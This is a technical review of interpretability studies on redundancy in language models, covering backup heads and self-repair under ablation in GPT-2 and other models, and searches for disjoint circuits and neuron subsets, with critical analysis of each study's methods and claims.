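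GPT-2 small is a *transformer* with 12 layers. At each word it keeps a running total of numbers, the *residual stream*, which the components in each layer read and add to. *Attention heads* move information from one word's position to another, and *MLPs* (small networks of neurons) process the information at a single position. After the last layer, the model rescales the total and converts it into *logits*, one score for each possible next word.

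The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of the IOI sentences, and the average difference was 3.56 logits. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and three *name mover heads* copy the remaining name to the output.

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences with three unrelated names. The right name's lead shrank by only 5%. Other heads now wrote the name to the output, and they called the eight strongest *backup name mover heads*. Four of these closely resembled the name movers, but two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

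A circuit without the backups can still match the intact model, so Wang and colleagues added a test called *completeness*. It removes the same heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$, and requires

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

to be small for every choice of $K$ within the circuit, where $F$ is the average lead of the right name. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and either is enough. If $C$ is one of them and $K$ is all of $C$, the circuit has nothing left but the model still works, so $C$ fails. Their own circuit of 26 heads, backups included, also failed. A targeted search found sets $K$ for which the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original lead.

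### Removing a part and restoring it

Researchers can test a component using a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which doesn't. *Noising* copies the component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. *Denoising* copies it from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows that the two tests can give opposite results, as removal and insertion did for input features. Noising finds both parts of an AND gate, where both are needed, but neither part of an OR gate, where either is enough, and denoising does the reverse.

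One suggestion is to treat backup heads as OR gates. This works for noising, but denoising depends on whether the backup is already active. Let $x$ be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and let the primary component be $A = x$. A backup that activates only when $A$ is inactive can be written $B = x(1-A)$, with output $A + B$. On the clean prompt, $A$ is 1 and $B$ is 0. If we noise $A$, $B$ rises to 1 and the output stays at 1. If we denoise $B$ on the corrupted prompt, we copy in its clean value of 0, so the output doesn't change.

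| Arrangement | Noise A | Noise B | Denoise A | Denoise B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: both needed | breaks | breaks | no effect | no effect |
| OR: both active | no effect | no effect | restores | restores |
| A with a dormant backup B | no effect | no effect | restores | no effect |
| A works alone, B irrelevant | breaks | no effect | restores | no effect |

The middle rows correspond to what philosophers call overdetermination and preemption. Every test of B alone gives the same result for the dormant backup as for the irrelevant part. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts the connections in the IOI circuit into AND gates, OR gates and "adders", whose inputs sum, and reports that OR gates usually join components in nearby layers. Testing in both directions can find both parts of an OR gate when they are active together, but it misses B in the third row.

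Denoising can also make a late component look sufficient on its own. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because the neuron's clean activation already reflects the information the head copied.

Removing two parts together gives more information than removing each one separately. With an OR gate or a dormant backup, the joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages. With an AND gate, it is smaller than the sum, because removing either part alone already breaks the behavior. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, which suggests that the backups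 are real.

The word "redundancy" can also refer to the opposite pattern. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) examines Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. For internal features linked to the same biological pathway, it reports a ratio of 1.0 when one feature is removed, 0.74 for two and 0.59 for three, and concludes that each feature carries a redundant copy of the pathway's information. If this ratio is the joint effect divided by the sum of the separate effects, as the paper's term "subadditive" implies, it is hard to reconcile with redundant copies, which would give a ratio above 1. A ratio below 1 fits features that depend on each other or whose removal damages the same later computation.

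### The Hydra effect and self-repair

GPT-2 small has only 124 million parameters, and IOI is a narrow task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its activations with those from other prompts.

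McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own addition to the residual stream contributes to the logit of the predicted word. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation should also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

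They also found a second kind of compensation. Some late MLPs lower a word's logit after earlier layers have raised it, and they lower it less when the earlier contribution is removed. Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to the logit and an MLP responds by subtracting 7, for a net contribution of 3. Ablating the attention layer removes both effects, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 10. The model seems to have repaired the other 7, although no component has replaced the lost layer.

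At the middle layers, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable after ablations at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance, but almost all of the compensation there came from MLPs subtracting less from the logit. The 70% therefore does not measure how much of the model has a backup.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads on ordinary text rather than whole layers on factual prompts. They ablated each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from its training data, and ran similar tests on several other models. They defined *self-repair* as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair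 is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Ablating a helpful head sometimes raised the logit of the correct word.

Part of the effect came from the rescaling at the end of the model. This step, called *LayerNorm*, divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else responds, the logit changes by

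$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the loss without any other component responding. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough figure.

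Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to a small number of neurons that subtract less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Different neurons did this on different prompts, and they doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

### Ranking heads by how much more they matter

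In July 2026, Gong and colleagues published a method for finding dormant backups, *conditional co-ablation* (CoAx). The researcher supplies a set $S$ of primary components. For every other component $u$, the method measures the effect of ablating $u$ twice, once with $S$ in place and once with $S$ already ablated. The score is the growth between the two:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal E(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal E(\delta z_u).$$

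Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in all the logits when $u$ is ablated in the intact model, and $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the change when $u$ is ablated after $S$. The function $\mathcal E$ gives the variance of each change across possible next words, weighted by their original probabilities and averaged over the prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit gives zero, as it should, because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

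In the toy backup above, ablating B has no effect while A works but removes the whole output once A is gone, so B's score is positive. An irrelevant part scores zero, as does any part whose removal has the same effect in both conditions. Gong and colleagues prove that comparing the two conditions is sometimes necessary, because a model can contain a backup and an irrelevant part with the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effects. No score based only on these can tell the two parts apart.

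They tested CoAx on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as $S$ and 141 candidate heads, eight of which are documented backups. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other candidate.

| Information used | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| intact model only | 0.665 |
| only the model with the name movers removed | 0.767 |
| CoAx, which compares the two | 0.941 |

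Other sets of three heads that did similar damage when removed gave an AUC of only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed. Holding the LayerNorm scale fixed raised the AUC to 0.983, which rules out rescaling as the source of the signal.

The documented labels favour this kind of method, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups for their influence on the output after the name movers were gone. A more useful test is whether these heads compensate for the missing name movers. On Gong and colleagues' prompts, removing the name movers reduced the correct name's lead from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers again but froze the backups at their original outputs, which lowered the lead by a further 0.57. Freezing CoAx's eight highest-ranked heads lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for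 eight random heads (with a wide spread).

The evidence beyond IOI is weaker. On four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, CoAx scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues used CoAx to complete circuits of *induction heads*, which continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text, these heads lead the model to predict "B" after a second "A". CoAx's choices beat random heads in all eight models, but beat each model's next induction heads in only five. The method also needs the primary set as a starting point, so it can't find a backup for a component nobody has identified.

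### Counterweights in the intact model

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that in most such compensation, a later component already responds to the primary one in the intact model. In their account, ablation only changes the signal that the later component responds to, rather than switching that component on. A single ablation can't distinguish the two accounts because it compares only two states, so they changed the signal gradually.

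Ahmad and colleagues had four models judge whether statements were true or false. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed in a single attribute. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. They set these core neurons to a chosen *dose* $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the neurons keep their normal value, at $\lambda = -1$ they take the value they have on the paired statement, and at $\lambda = 0$ they take the midpoint, which favours neither answer.

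Ordinary ablation doesn't control this dose. Suppose a core neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, with a neutral value of 4. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which supplies strong evidence for "false" rather than just removing the evidence for "true".

If a later component switched on after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then rise at some dose. Ahmad and colleagues instead found approximately straight lines:

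$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $E_r$ is how much component $r$ supports the correct verdict. They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contribution at ½ and −½. The predictions explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. A negative slope makes a component a *counterweight*, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues had selected components whose outputs relate to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. The size of the slope could also be partly predicted from the model's weights alone. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

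This is good evidence against a sudden switch within the range of doses tested, though other smooth curves might fit as well. It doesn't show that there is no second route, because a negative slope is compatible with two quite different roles. Take two components with $\gamma = -3$:

| Component | Contribution with the core intact ($\lambda = 1$) | Contribution with no signal from the core ($\lambda = 0$) |
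|---|---|---|
| own = 0 | −3 | 0 |
| own = 4 | 1 | 4 |

Ahmad and colleagues would call each of these a counterweight. The first only stops opposing the verdict, like the MLPs that subtract less. The second supports the right answer using information that didn't come from the core, so it provides another route.

The IOI backups as a group look more like the second component. By Gong and colleagues' measure, they already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so they were not fully dormant, and their contribution grew steadily as more name movers were removed. Both findings fit a standing response better than a switch. But the correct name kept most of its lead without the name movers, which could not happen if the other heads had only stopped reducing it. For the true-or-false task, the slopes alone don't determine how many of the 52 counterweights provide a second route. Ahmad and colleagues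 studied that task at a single answer position and leave open whether the law extends to longer generated text.

### A search that found no backup

Some behaviours seem to have no backup mechanism. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied whether a model predicts a living agent or an inanimate cause. "The victim was examined by the" should be followed by a word like "doctor", while "The victim was blinded by the" should be followed by a word like "light". They compared the average logits of several hundred nouns of each kind in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B.

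Punzo and colleagues found a circuit in each model that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two prompts. It used 1.74% of the connections in Qwen and 7–13% in the others. Removing only the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced the recovered difference to below 10% in all four models, and removing other sets of 20 did no comparable damage. They then removed these 20 connections, and separately the whole circuit, and repeated the search on what was left, but found no strong backup in either case.

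The result is evidence against a compact backup independent of the circuit, but it doesn't rule out other kinds. The first MLP was among the most important components in every model. If two routes both depend on it, cutting its connections disables both. The larger circuits might also have contained both routes, in which case removing the circuit would remove the backup too. Punzo and colleagues say that their circuits are neither complete nor unique, and that another metric, pair of prompts or type of intervention might identify different ones. They also used only sentence pairs that the model handled correctly, and chose high-confidence pairs for the search. Other researchers have found complete circuits for one behaviour that share few connections, as the next section describes.

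### Why training produces spare parts

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes this compensation, since a network that loses random units during training benefits from having others that can do the same job. But McGrath and colleagues' Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still compensated, so dropout isn't necessary, although it may have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjectured instead that training updates might occasionally break a component, which would favor robustness in the same way, but this remains untested.

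A simpler possibility is that the backups have other functions. Wang and colleagues doubted that training would produce perfectly redundant parts, but thought that parts with different roles could overlap on a narrow task. Rushing and Nanda later found that the backup name movers also move names in ordinary text, when the main name movers are intact. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the main name movers normally read, the backups began to move names on the IOI task too. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal and that the main name movers, which come earlier in the model, usually act on it first.

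Rushing and Nanda connect this to the *iterative inference hypothesis* that each layer improves a running guess at the next word instead of performing one fixed step. If an early head doesn't correct an error, a later head still can. The hypothesis doesn't cover everything, since they noticed little self-repair for induction heads and for the heads that copy the previous word.

Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, look for the cause in the training data. Suppose a document has a hidden topic $z$, and each passage $x_i$ has a hidden subtopic that depends on it. Every passage then offers separate evidence about the topic, and the evidence adds up:

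$$\log p(z \mid x_1,\dots,x_m) = \log p(z) + \sum_{i=1}^m e_i(z, x_i) - \log p(x_1,\dots,x_m),$$

where $e_i$ is the log-probability of passage $i$ given the topic. They assume that the training updates for different pieces of evidence barely interfere with each other, and argue that gradient descent will then tend to develop a separate part of the network for each piece. The result is several parts that estimate the same topic.

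To derive the Hydra effect from this, they assume that the output has diminishing returns as these parts add up. Suppose the output is the square root of the total and two parts contribute 1 each. Removing one lowers the output from 1.41 to 1, a loss of 0.41. Removing the other then lowers it from 1 to 0, so the second part matters more once the first is gone, even though its own behaviour hasn't changed. They also state a stronger formal theorem, that removing one part leaves the expected output at least as high as before. The listed assumptions don't seem to guarantee this. A plain sum satisfies their condition on diminishing returns, which allows zero curvature, yet removing a positive term from a sum always lowers it.

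Their experiments support the broader idea. They trained small transformers on sequences with a hidden topic and on sequences with similar surface statistics but no topic. Heads compensated for each other much more in the models trained on sequences with a topic (a difference of 1.8 standard deviations at the end of training). Compensation between whole layers differed less, and that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The two conditions on updates and diminishing returns held in both kinds of model, so they are not enough to produce compensation.

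They then trained larger models, some on text from an artificial grammar and others on text in which each word depends only on the few before it. Layers compensated for each other in the model trained on the grammar, but not in the model trained on the other text. The compensation was even stronger than in OLMo-1B, a model trained on natural language.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of hierarchy, because both control datasets also lack any long-range topic, so a model has no reason to combine evidence from distant passages. The formula doesn't depend on subtopics either, since evidence adds up the same way if the topic influences each passage directly. A third dataset, with a shared topic but no subtopics, would show whether backup components come from hierarchy or simply from training data that offers the same information more than once.

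## Does a behaviour have one circuit?

Researchers found the backup heads in GPT-2 small by damaging the model and seeing which other heads took over. This doesn't show whether an undamaged model contains several circuits that can each reproduce the same behaviour alone. Researchers have looked for such circuits by listing every possible circuit in very small networks, by searching GPT-2 small for circuits that don't overlap, and by testing every subset of a few neurons in newer models.

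### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks so small that they could test every circuit. The networks computed logical functions of two inputs, such as exclusive-or (XOR). A full explanation of such a network has to include both its algorithm and where in the network that algorithm runs, and researchers can look for either first.

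One strategy is to find the circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues delete everything outside a candidate circuit and measure its error,

$$1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb 1[S(x) = g(x)],$$

where $S(x)$ is the circuit's answer, $g(x)$ is the whole network's answer and $X$ is the set of test inputs. For each circuit with zero error, they look for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate. A reading divides the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s, and it is valid if the gate always gives the right label when applied to the labels of the neurons that feed it.

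In the other strategy, the researcher starts with an algorithm, such as "A or B, but not both", and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values. To test the chosen neurons, the researcher copies their activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with zero error in an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Each circuit had 535.8 interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. They also started from two algorithms and looked for where each could be placed in the network. This gave 159 *perfect minimal mappings*, with some for each algorithm. These are placements that pass every swap and that no other passing placement already covers.

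These totals overstate the number of rival mechanisms. A circuit counts as perfect even if it is a smaller perfect circuit with harmless parts added. If three spare edges can each be present or absent without affecting the answer, one working circuit is counted as eight.

Some of the interpretations also differ only in wording. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. In half of them, neuron $p$ is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and neuron $q$ is 1 only when both inputs are 0.

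| Inputs | $p$ | $q$ | "$p$ or $q$" | "$p$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| one of each | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The list includes both "$p$ or $q$" and "$p$" as interpretations of a later neuron. They would differ only if $p$ were 0 and $q$ were 1, which no input can cause. The algorithms include similar duplicates. Two of the four that fitted this network are "not (A and B), and (A or B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))", which are logically equivalent and map to the same neurons with some of the labels reversed.

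Other readings do conflict. A different neuron in the same circuit is most active when both inputs are 1, less active when both are 0, and least active when they differ. The neuron detects whether the inputs are equal if the researcher counts the top two activity levels as 1, but it is an AND gate if only the top level counts as 1. Both readings meet the criteria, because the researcher can choose a gate for the next neuron to suit either one. So the criteria fail to single out one explanation, even if far fewer than 45,543 are worth distinguishing.

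When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first counts are too low because Méloux and colleagues skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

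Training one network to compute several gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear change. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall, because a network with more to do should use its neurons more efficiently. Language models are far wider than these networks, which suggests more explanations, but they also do far more tasks, which suggests fewer. We can't tell from the toy experiments which effect is stronger.

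Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It has two hidden layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and a single output. They cut it at the first of the three-neuron layers and found 3,209 valid circuits in the part after the cut. Each of these can be joined to the entire part before the cut to make a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits too. But these circuits differ only in the part after the cut, which is about as small as the XOR networks, so this is weak evidence about large layers.

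### Searching GPT-2 for circuits that avoid each other

As a graph of attention heads and MLPs, GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, too many for anyone to list every circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore use an optimiser to find one circuit, then run the optimiser again with a penalty for reusing the same edges.

They build on a method called DiscoGP, which learns which of a model's weights and edges to keep, without changing the weights' values. Chen and colleagues use it to select only edges and leave all the weights in place. Each edge $e$ has a learnable number $l_e$, and the function $\sigma$ turns it into a value between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the optimiser favours keeping the edge. Random noise then helps to decide whether the edge is on or off in a given training step. An edge that is off passes on zero. The optimiser minimises

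$$L_F + \lambda_s L_S + \lambda_c L_C + \lambda_o L_O,$$

where the $\lambda$s set the weight of each term.

- *Fidelity* ($L_F$) penalises wrong answers from the circuit when everything else is off.
- *Sparsity* ($L_S$) is $\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\sigma(l_e)$, which charges for every edge in the full set $E$.
- *Completeness* ($L_C$) penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can still do the task without it.
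- *Overlap* ($L_O$) is $\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$, an extra charge for edges in $R$, the circuit already found.

A new edge therefore adds a penalty of up to $\lambda_s/|E|$, and an old one up to $(\lambda_s+\lambda_o)/|E|$. The optimiser can still reuse an old edge if that edge improves the circuit enough to outweigh the larger penalty.

On the IOI task from the previous section, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both were right on 100% of the prompts. They shared only 96 of their 2,351 combined edges, or 4.1%. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on all nine of their task sets, which mostly test grammar.

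| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | Overlap | Overlap without the penalty | Edges in all of 20 circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% | 11 |
| Gender ("Margaret is describing herself") | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% | 15 |
| Number ("Ruth wasn't discussing herself") | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% | 10 |
| Determiner and noun ("these eyes") | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% | 17 |
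| Argument names in Python documentation | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 18 |

The fourth column compares two runs that differ only in their random starting points. It shows that repeating the search produces a mostly different circuit even without the penalty. The penalty reduces the overlap further and sometimes lowers accuracy. On the number task, the less accurate of the two circuits scored 98.7% without the penalty and 91.3% with it.

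Chen and colleagues describe the low overlaps as close to chance. For IOI, two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges and overlap by 1.9%, so the real circuits overlap about twice as much as expected by chance. That is still very little, but overlap figures are hard to interpret without such a baseline. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, give an example from models they trained to write steps of formal proofs. When they extracted circuits from one model repeatedly, the most important groups of connections overlapped by 78–80%, but random selections of the same size overlapped by 75–77%. In another comparison, the overlap between two models' main attention heads fell from 67% to 3% when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally scored heads at random instead of by position in the list.

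Overlap between components calls for the same caution as overlap between edges. The two IOI circuits have 64% of their components in common, but each includes about 70% of all the components in the graph, and random selections of that size would overlap by 54%. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that component-level circuits overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions.

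Chen and colleagues then found 20 circuits for each task, which gives the last column of the table. The 20 IOI circuits used 7,382 edges between them, and only 11 of those edges were in every circuit. They take this as evidence that the circuits don't converge on a common core. An intersection can only shrink as more sets join it, though, so a small one isn't surprising. Twenty random sets of the same size would cover about 14,300 edges and would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them. The actual circuits cover about half that many and agree on 11. They differ greatly from each other, but they draw on a limited pool of edges and return to a few of them every time. (The next section examines those few.)

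The result also holds for an older method called ACDC, which works backwards from the last layer and removes each edge whose removal hardly changes the output. When Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer, it returned different circuits for IOI, much as the greedy search for input features did in the OR example. These circuits had more in common than DiscoGP's, with an average of 353 edges, of which 174 were in every run. The choice of training objective also affects how much circuits overlap, which matters for a later section on stricter criteria.

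Chen and colleagues repeated the search on a second model, Pythia-160M, and found 39 edges common to 20 IOI circuits. Those circuits were larger and averaged only 79.6% accuracy, so they are less convincing as complete explanations of the task.

### Many subsets, few distinguishable outputs

Chen and colleagues also give a theorem meant to explain why so many circuits exist. It assumes each edge adds a fixed amount to the output, so a circuit's output depends only on the sum of its edges' contributions.

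Suppose six edges add 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to the correct name's lead. They have 64 subsets but only 22 possible totals, from 0 to 21, so many subsets must have the same total as another subset. For example, {1, 6}, {2, 5} and {3, 4} all add up to 7, and no two of them share an edge.

The general argument replaces these numbers with vectors. Let $\mathbf s_e$ list what edge $e$ adds to every output score on every prompt. It has $D$ entries, none larger than $B$ in absolute value. There are $\binom{E}{s}$ circuits with $s$ of the $E$ edges. If we round each total to the nearest multiple of a small number $\delta$, the number of distinguishable totals is at most

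$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}.$$

If there are more circuits than distinguishable totals, at least two circuits must round to the same total, so their outputs differ by at most $\delta$. If there are enough circuits per total, some pair with the same total must also have low overlap, because the circuits can't all be near-copies of each other.

The last step uses the model's *margin*, which is the right answer's lead over its highest-scoring rival. If the margin is at least $\gamma$, a circuit whose scores each differ from the model's by less than $\gamma/2$ still gives the right answer.

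Even if two circuits agree with each other, the argument doesn't show that they agree with the model. In the example with six edges, suppose the right name needs a total of at least 10 to beat its rival. The full model has a total of 21, so it gets the answer right. The three pairs of edges that each total 7 agree perfectly with each other, but all get it wrong. The theorem closes this gap by assuming that a pruned circuit's scores stay close to the full model's, which is most of what it was supposed to explain.

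The counting argument is also weaker than it looks, because $D$ is an exponent and grows with the number of prompts. In the simplified graph that the proof uses, GPT-2 small has 156 edges, one for each head and MLP, so it has about $10^{47}$ subsets of edges. If each prompt gives a single number with only ten distinguishable values, 47 prompts allow $10^{47}$ possible totals, and the argument no longer guarantees that any two subsets coincide. The finer graph in the experiments has about $10^{1937}$ subsets of 1,000 edges, but just under 2,000 prompts would be enough to exceed that too. Outputs on similar prompts are probably correlated, which would make coincidences much more common than in this worst case, but the theorem doesn't account for that.

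The assumption that edges add fixed amounts is doubtful as well. The circuits leave out about 96% of the edges, and removing even three heads changes what other heads write, as the previous section described. The proof also leaves out the rescaling step that accounted for part of that self-repair. The subset-sum argument makes it plausible that many circuits give the same answers, but the experiments are much better evidence that GPT-2 contains such circuits.

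### Can an optimiser find a circuit that the model doesn't use?

Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from backup heads because all of the circuits are active when the model runs normally. However, their own completeness results make it hard to accept that the circuits are redundant in this way.

Removing the 1,158-edge circuit lowers accuracy on IOI to 46.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. This removes only 96 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges, leaving 93% in place. If the two circuits were independent routes joined by an OR rule, the model would still get the answer right. Removing the 1,289-edge circuit instead gives almost the same accuracy, 45.8%.

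Perhaps both circuits need something that the 96 shared edges do. Or the rest of the model may interfere with one circuit when the other is missing. Either way, the loss function favours this pattern, because its completeness term lowers the loss when the optimiser includes edges whose removal breaks the whole model.

A more general worry is that a search can assemble a behaviour from parts that the model never uses in that combination. Learned masks can do this with individual weights. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) notes that choosing which weights to keep, without changing any, can produce an accurate subnetwork even when the weights are random. *Double-Scoring* (2026) finds masks that make a small network perform several medical image tasks. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations even in untrained networks that happened to compute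 a logic gate.

Masks over edges have much less freedom than masks over weights, since GPT-2 small has 124 million weights and only about 32,500 edges. The 2021 work also confirmed that masks perform substantially better on trained networks than on random ones, so they do pick up something learned in training. But an IOI circuit only has to score the correct name above the other one, and an optimiser that can keep or remove each of about 32,500 edges may have many ways to achieve that.

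*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends controlling for this problem by running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. (The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) If the overlap-penalised search also found accurate circuits in a randomised GPT-2, finding them in the trained model would be poor evidence of how that model works. If the search found none in the randomised copy, the circuits would at least depend on what the model had learned.

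Some models appear to use several circuits at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites 2024 research on Llama-2 7B in which several circuits wrote the answer in parallel while the model reasoned step by step. This is closer to simultaneous overdetermination than a dormant backup is, although any one of the circuits may not have been enough alone.

A behaviour can also have several circuits because researchers have grouped different behaviours under one name. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found a circuit for each variant of a task, using 600 prompts per variant, and tested it on the other variants. Circuits often failed to transfer. For some pairs of IOI variants, in all three models tested, neither circuit could account for the model's behaviour on the other variant's prompts. Two researchers using slightly different prompts could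 therefore report different circuits and both be right. But this can't explain Chen and colleagues' pair, since both of those circuits handle the same mix of prompts.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published a demonstration with the language model Qwen3-32B, which answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary and whether other neurons would work equally well.

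Yavuz used smaller models and two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model has to get from the film to Simba, the *bridge*, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote their activations at the last word of the prompt with their values on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer had flipped if "Simba" then scored higher than "Scar". Twelve neurons have only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, so Yavuz could test every subset.

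| Model | Questions | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Questions with two disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer. The selected group did in 28 cases, but the whole group was rarely necessary. In 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer.

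Disjoint subsets were more common when the model's confidence was low. Yavuz measured confidence as the right answer's logit minus the bridge's. When this difference was below 4, disjoint subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13 when it was larger. Yavuz calls this result exploratory because he chose the cut-off after seeing the Qwen results and the same questions recur across models.

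Disjoint subsets are unsurprising here because the neurons' effects nearly added up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the lead is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight out of 12 must overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases. Disjoint subsets can therefore appear just because the group has more than enough total effect, even without two distinct mechanisms.

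The disjoint subsets also need more checking. Yavuz identified them from the scores of the two candidate answers and didn't confirm that the model would write the bridge. He did check four small subsets on the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B, and all four produced "Simba", but they shared two neurons, so they weren't disjoint. The counts cover only the 12 chosen neurons and exclude any alternatives elsewhere in the model.

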